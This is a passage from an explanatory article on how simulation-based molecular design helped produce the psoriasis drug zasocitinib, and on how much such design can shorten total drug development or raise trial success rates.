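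The team then screened 2.4 million commercially available compounds by docking and used FEP+ to explore new core structures. Within three months it had several that bound the regulatory domain extremely tightly, and it chose zasocitinib less than two years after switching. Extrapolations' *Selective TYK2 Inhibition*, an account published by Schrödinger, says that the team assessed more than 13,000 compounds with FEP+ and that testing them experimentally would have taken over five years. Neither account gives the number of molecules chemists made in the series that led to zasocitinib.

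A traditional project wouldn't have made all 13,000, so the five years don't measure the time saved. Schrödinger's slides in the National Academies' *New Dimensions* (2023) give a more realistic comparison, with about 5,000 molecules made over 4 to 6 years in traditional design and fewer than 1,000 over 1.5 to 3 years with simulation. In another Schrödinger project, for a cancer drug, machine learning scored 8.2 billion molecules, physics-based methods scored 12,186, and chemists made 230. These figures come from Schrödinger, which sells the software, and the slides don't compare matched projects.

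Jeb Keiper, Nimbus's chief executive, recalls that the company originally aimed to produce five drug candidates in two years for $10 million. It produced one in five years for $50 million, though that sum included other research.

### From binding to patients

In laboratory tests, zasocitinib bound TYK2's regulatory domain with a K of 0.0038 nanomolar. Its K for JAK1 was 5,000 nanomolar, which means it bound more than a million times more weakly. But binding to an isolated protein is very different from having an effect in the body. Schrödinger's data show that it took 8.4 nanomolar to halve TYK2's signaling in human blood cells and 51 nanomolar to halve a related response in whole blood. Cell membranes, competing substances and blood proteins that a molecule can stick to all get in its way, and the binding calculation includes none of them. Mouse blood needed 347 nanomolar, about seven times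 as much as human blood, so there is also a gap between animal tests and humans.

The investor's blog post LifeSciVC's *Takeda Acquires Nimbus’ Tyk2 Autoimmune Program* (2022) gives most of the drug's history, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives the latest steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Late 2011 | First computer search for molecules that bind TYK2 |
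| November 2019 | Application to start human trials |
| Spring 2021 | Results of a 28-day trial in patients, after delays from Covid |
| August 2021 to November 2022 | Medium-sized (phase 2b) trial |
| December 2022 | Takeda agrees to buy the drug for up to $6 billion |
| September 2026 | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun a priority review |
| Mid-March 2027 | FDA decision due |

Takeda ran two phase 3 trials, with 692 and 1,108 participants, according to RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 study of oral zasocitinib in plaque psoriasis*. After 16 weeks, about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin. ChemXplore's *Takeda’s Zasocitinib* gives rates of 33.4% and 25.2% for completely clear skin.

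Another phase 3 trial compared zasocitinib directly with deucravacitinib, a TYK2 drug that Bristol Myers Squibb has sold as Sotyktu since 2022. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, Stein Gold (2026) reports that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. As of October 2026, European regulators were also reviewing zasocitinib.

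Simulation helped produce zasocitinib, which looks like a better drug than its competitor, but it will reach patients more than four years later if the FDA approves it on schedule.

### What faster design can save

Simulated binding speeds up only the design stage. Suppose design takes a share f of the total development time and becomes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole process then becomes

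1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If design takes a quarter of the time, making it twice as fast speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.14. Making it instant gives only 1/0.75 = 1.33.

For zasocitinib, human trials and review will have taken seven years and four months, from November 2019 to March 2027. The value of f depends on what counts as design:

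| What counts as design | Share of total, f | Design twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years, from the switch of site to the chosen molecule | 0.21 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Five years, the middle of Schrödinger's range for traditional design | 0.41 | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.68 |
| Eight years, everything from the first search to the trial application | 0.52 | 1.35 | 1.89 | 2.09 |

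The first row leaves out the safety tests between choosing the molecule and applying for trials. Including them as a fixed stage would make f a little smaller. The last row overstates the benefit of simulation because its eight years include these safety tests and the work on the abandoned site. With a faster simulator, Nimbus might have learned sooner how hard it was to make that first group of molecules selective, but it would still have had to learn that the second site worked.

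Schrödinger's own comparison leads to a similar result. If simulation cuts design from five years to two and a quarter, and the rest of development takes as long as it did for zasocitinib, the total falls from about 12.3 years to 9.6. Saving nearly three years matters a great deal to patients and to a company with an expiring patent, but the whole process becomes only 1.29 times as fast.

As in the speed-limit argument from the first section, much of the remaining time can't shrink just because a computer is faster. Patients in the psoriasis trials needed 16 weeks of treatment for the main result, and researchers followed some of them for about a year to see whether the effect lasted. Trials must also be large enough to reveal rare harms. They need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000. Takeda's phase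 3 results cover nearly that many patients.

### Whether better candidates succeed more often

Simulation might produce better drugs, not just the same drugs sooner as the arithmetic above assumes, and fewer failures could be worth more than faster design. If one in ten candidates that enter human trials becomes an approved drug, a company needs ten candidates, on average, for each success. If better molecules raised the rate to two in ten, it would need five. The same spending on trials would then produce twice as many drugs, a larger gain than could come from speeding up a stage that takes a quarter of the time.

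The comparison with deucravacitinib is good evidence that the quality of the molecule matters. Both drugs block the same enzyme through the same mechanism, so the difference in results must come mainly from the molecules and their doses. Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes the difference partly to selectivity for TYK2 over the JAK enzymes, which she cites as more than a million-fold for zasocitinib and about 87-fold for deucravacitinib. Zasocitinib's designers had used FEP+ to pursue this selectivity.

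Her other explanation is that zasocitinib blocks a key inflammatory signal for over 24 hours, compared with just under five for deucravacitinib. The duration depends on binding, but also on the dose and how quickly the body removes the drug. A free-energy calculation can't predict how long a drug stays in the blood, so simulated binding deserves only part of the credit.

Tight and selective binding also can't prevent failures that come from the target itself. A drug that blocks a protein perfectly will still fail in trials if blocking that protein doesn't treat the disease, and if blocking it causes harm, a more effective blocker may cause more. Stein Gold notes that acne was more common with zasocitinib than with a placebo, and slightly more common than with deucravacitinib. Most cases were mild or moderate, but the higher rates suggest that greater selectivity doesn't remove every side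 effect.

Nimbus reduced the first risk by choosing its targets carefully. It picked TYK2 partly because human genetics already linked the enzyme to autoimmune disease, and partly because researchers had detailed structures of the protein for the simulations. By the time zasocitinib entered trials, Bristol Myers Squibb's work had also supported targeting the new binding site. With these advantages, the project might have had a better chance than most even with traditional design.

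One successful drug can't show that the success rate has risen, especially one that became well known because it succeeded. At a success rate of one in ten, some simulation-designed drugs would reach the market even if simulation made no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, researchers would need to follow about 200 simulation-designed candidates and 200 comparable candidates designed without simulation until each had failed or won approval. If the trials took as long as zasocitinib's, the study would finish most of a decade after the last candidate entered trials.
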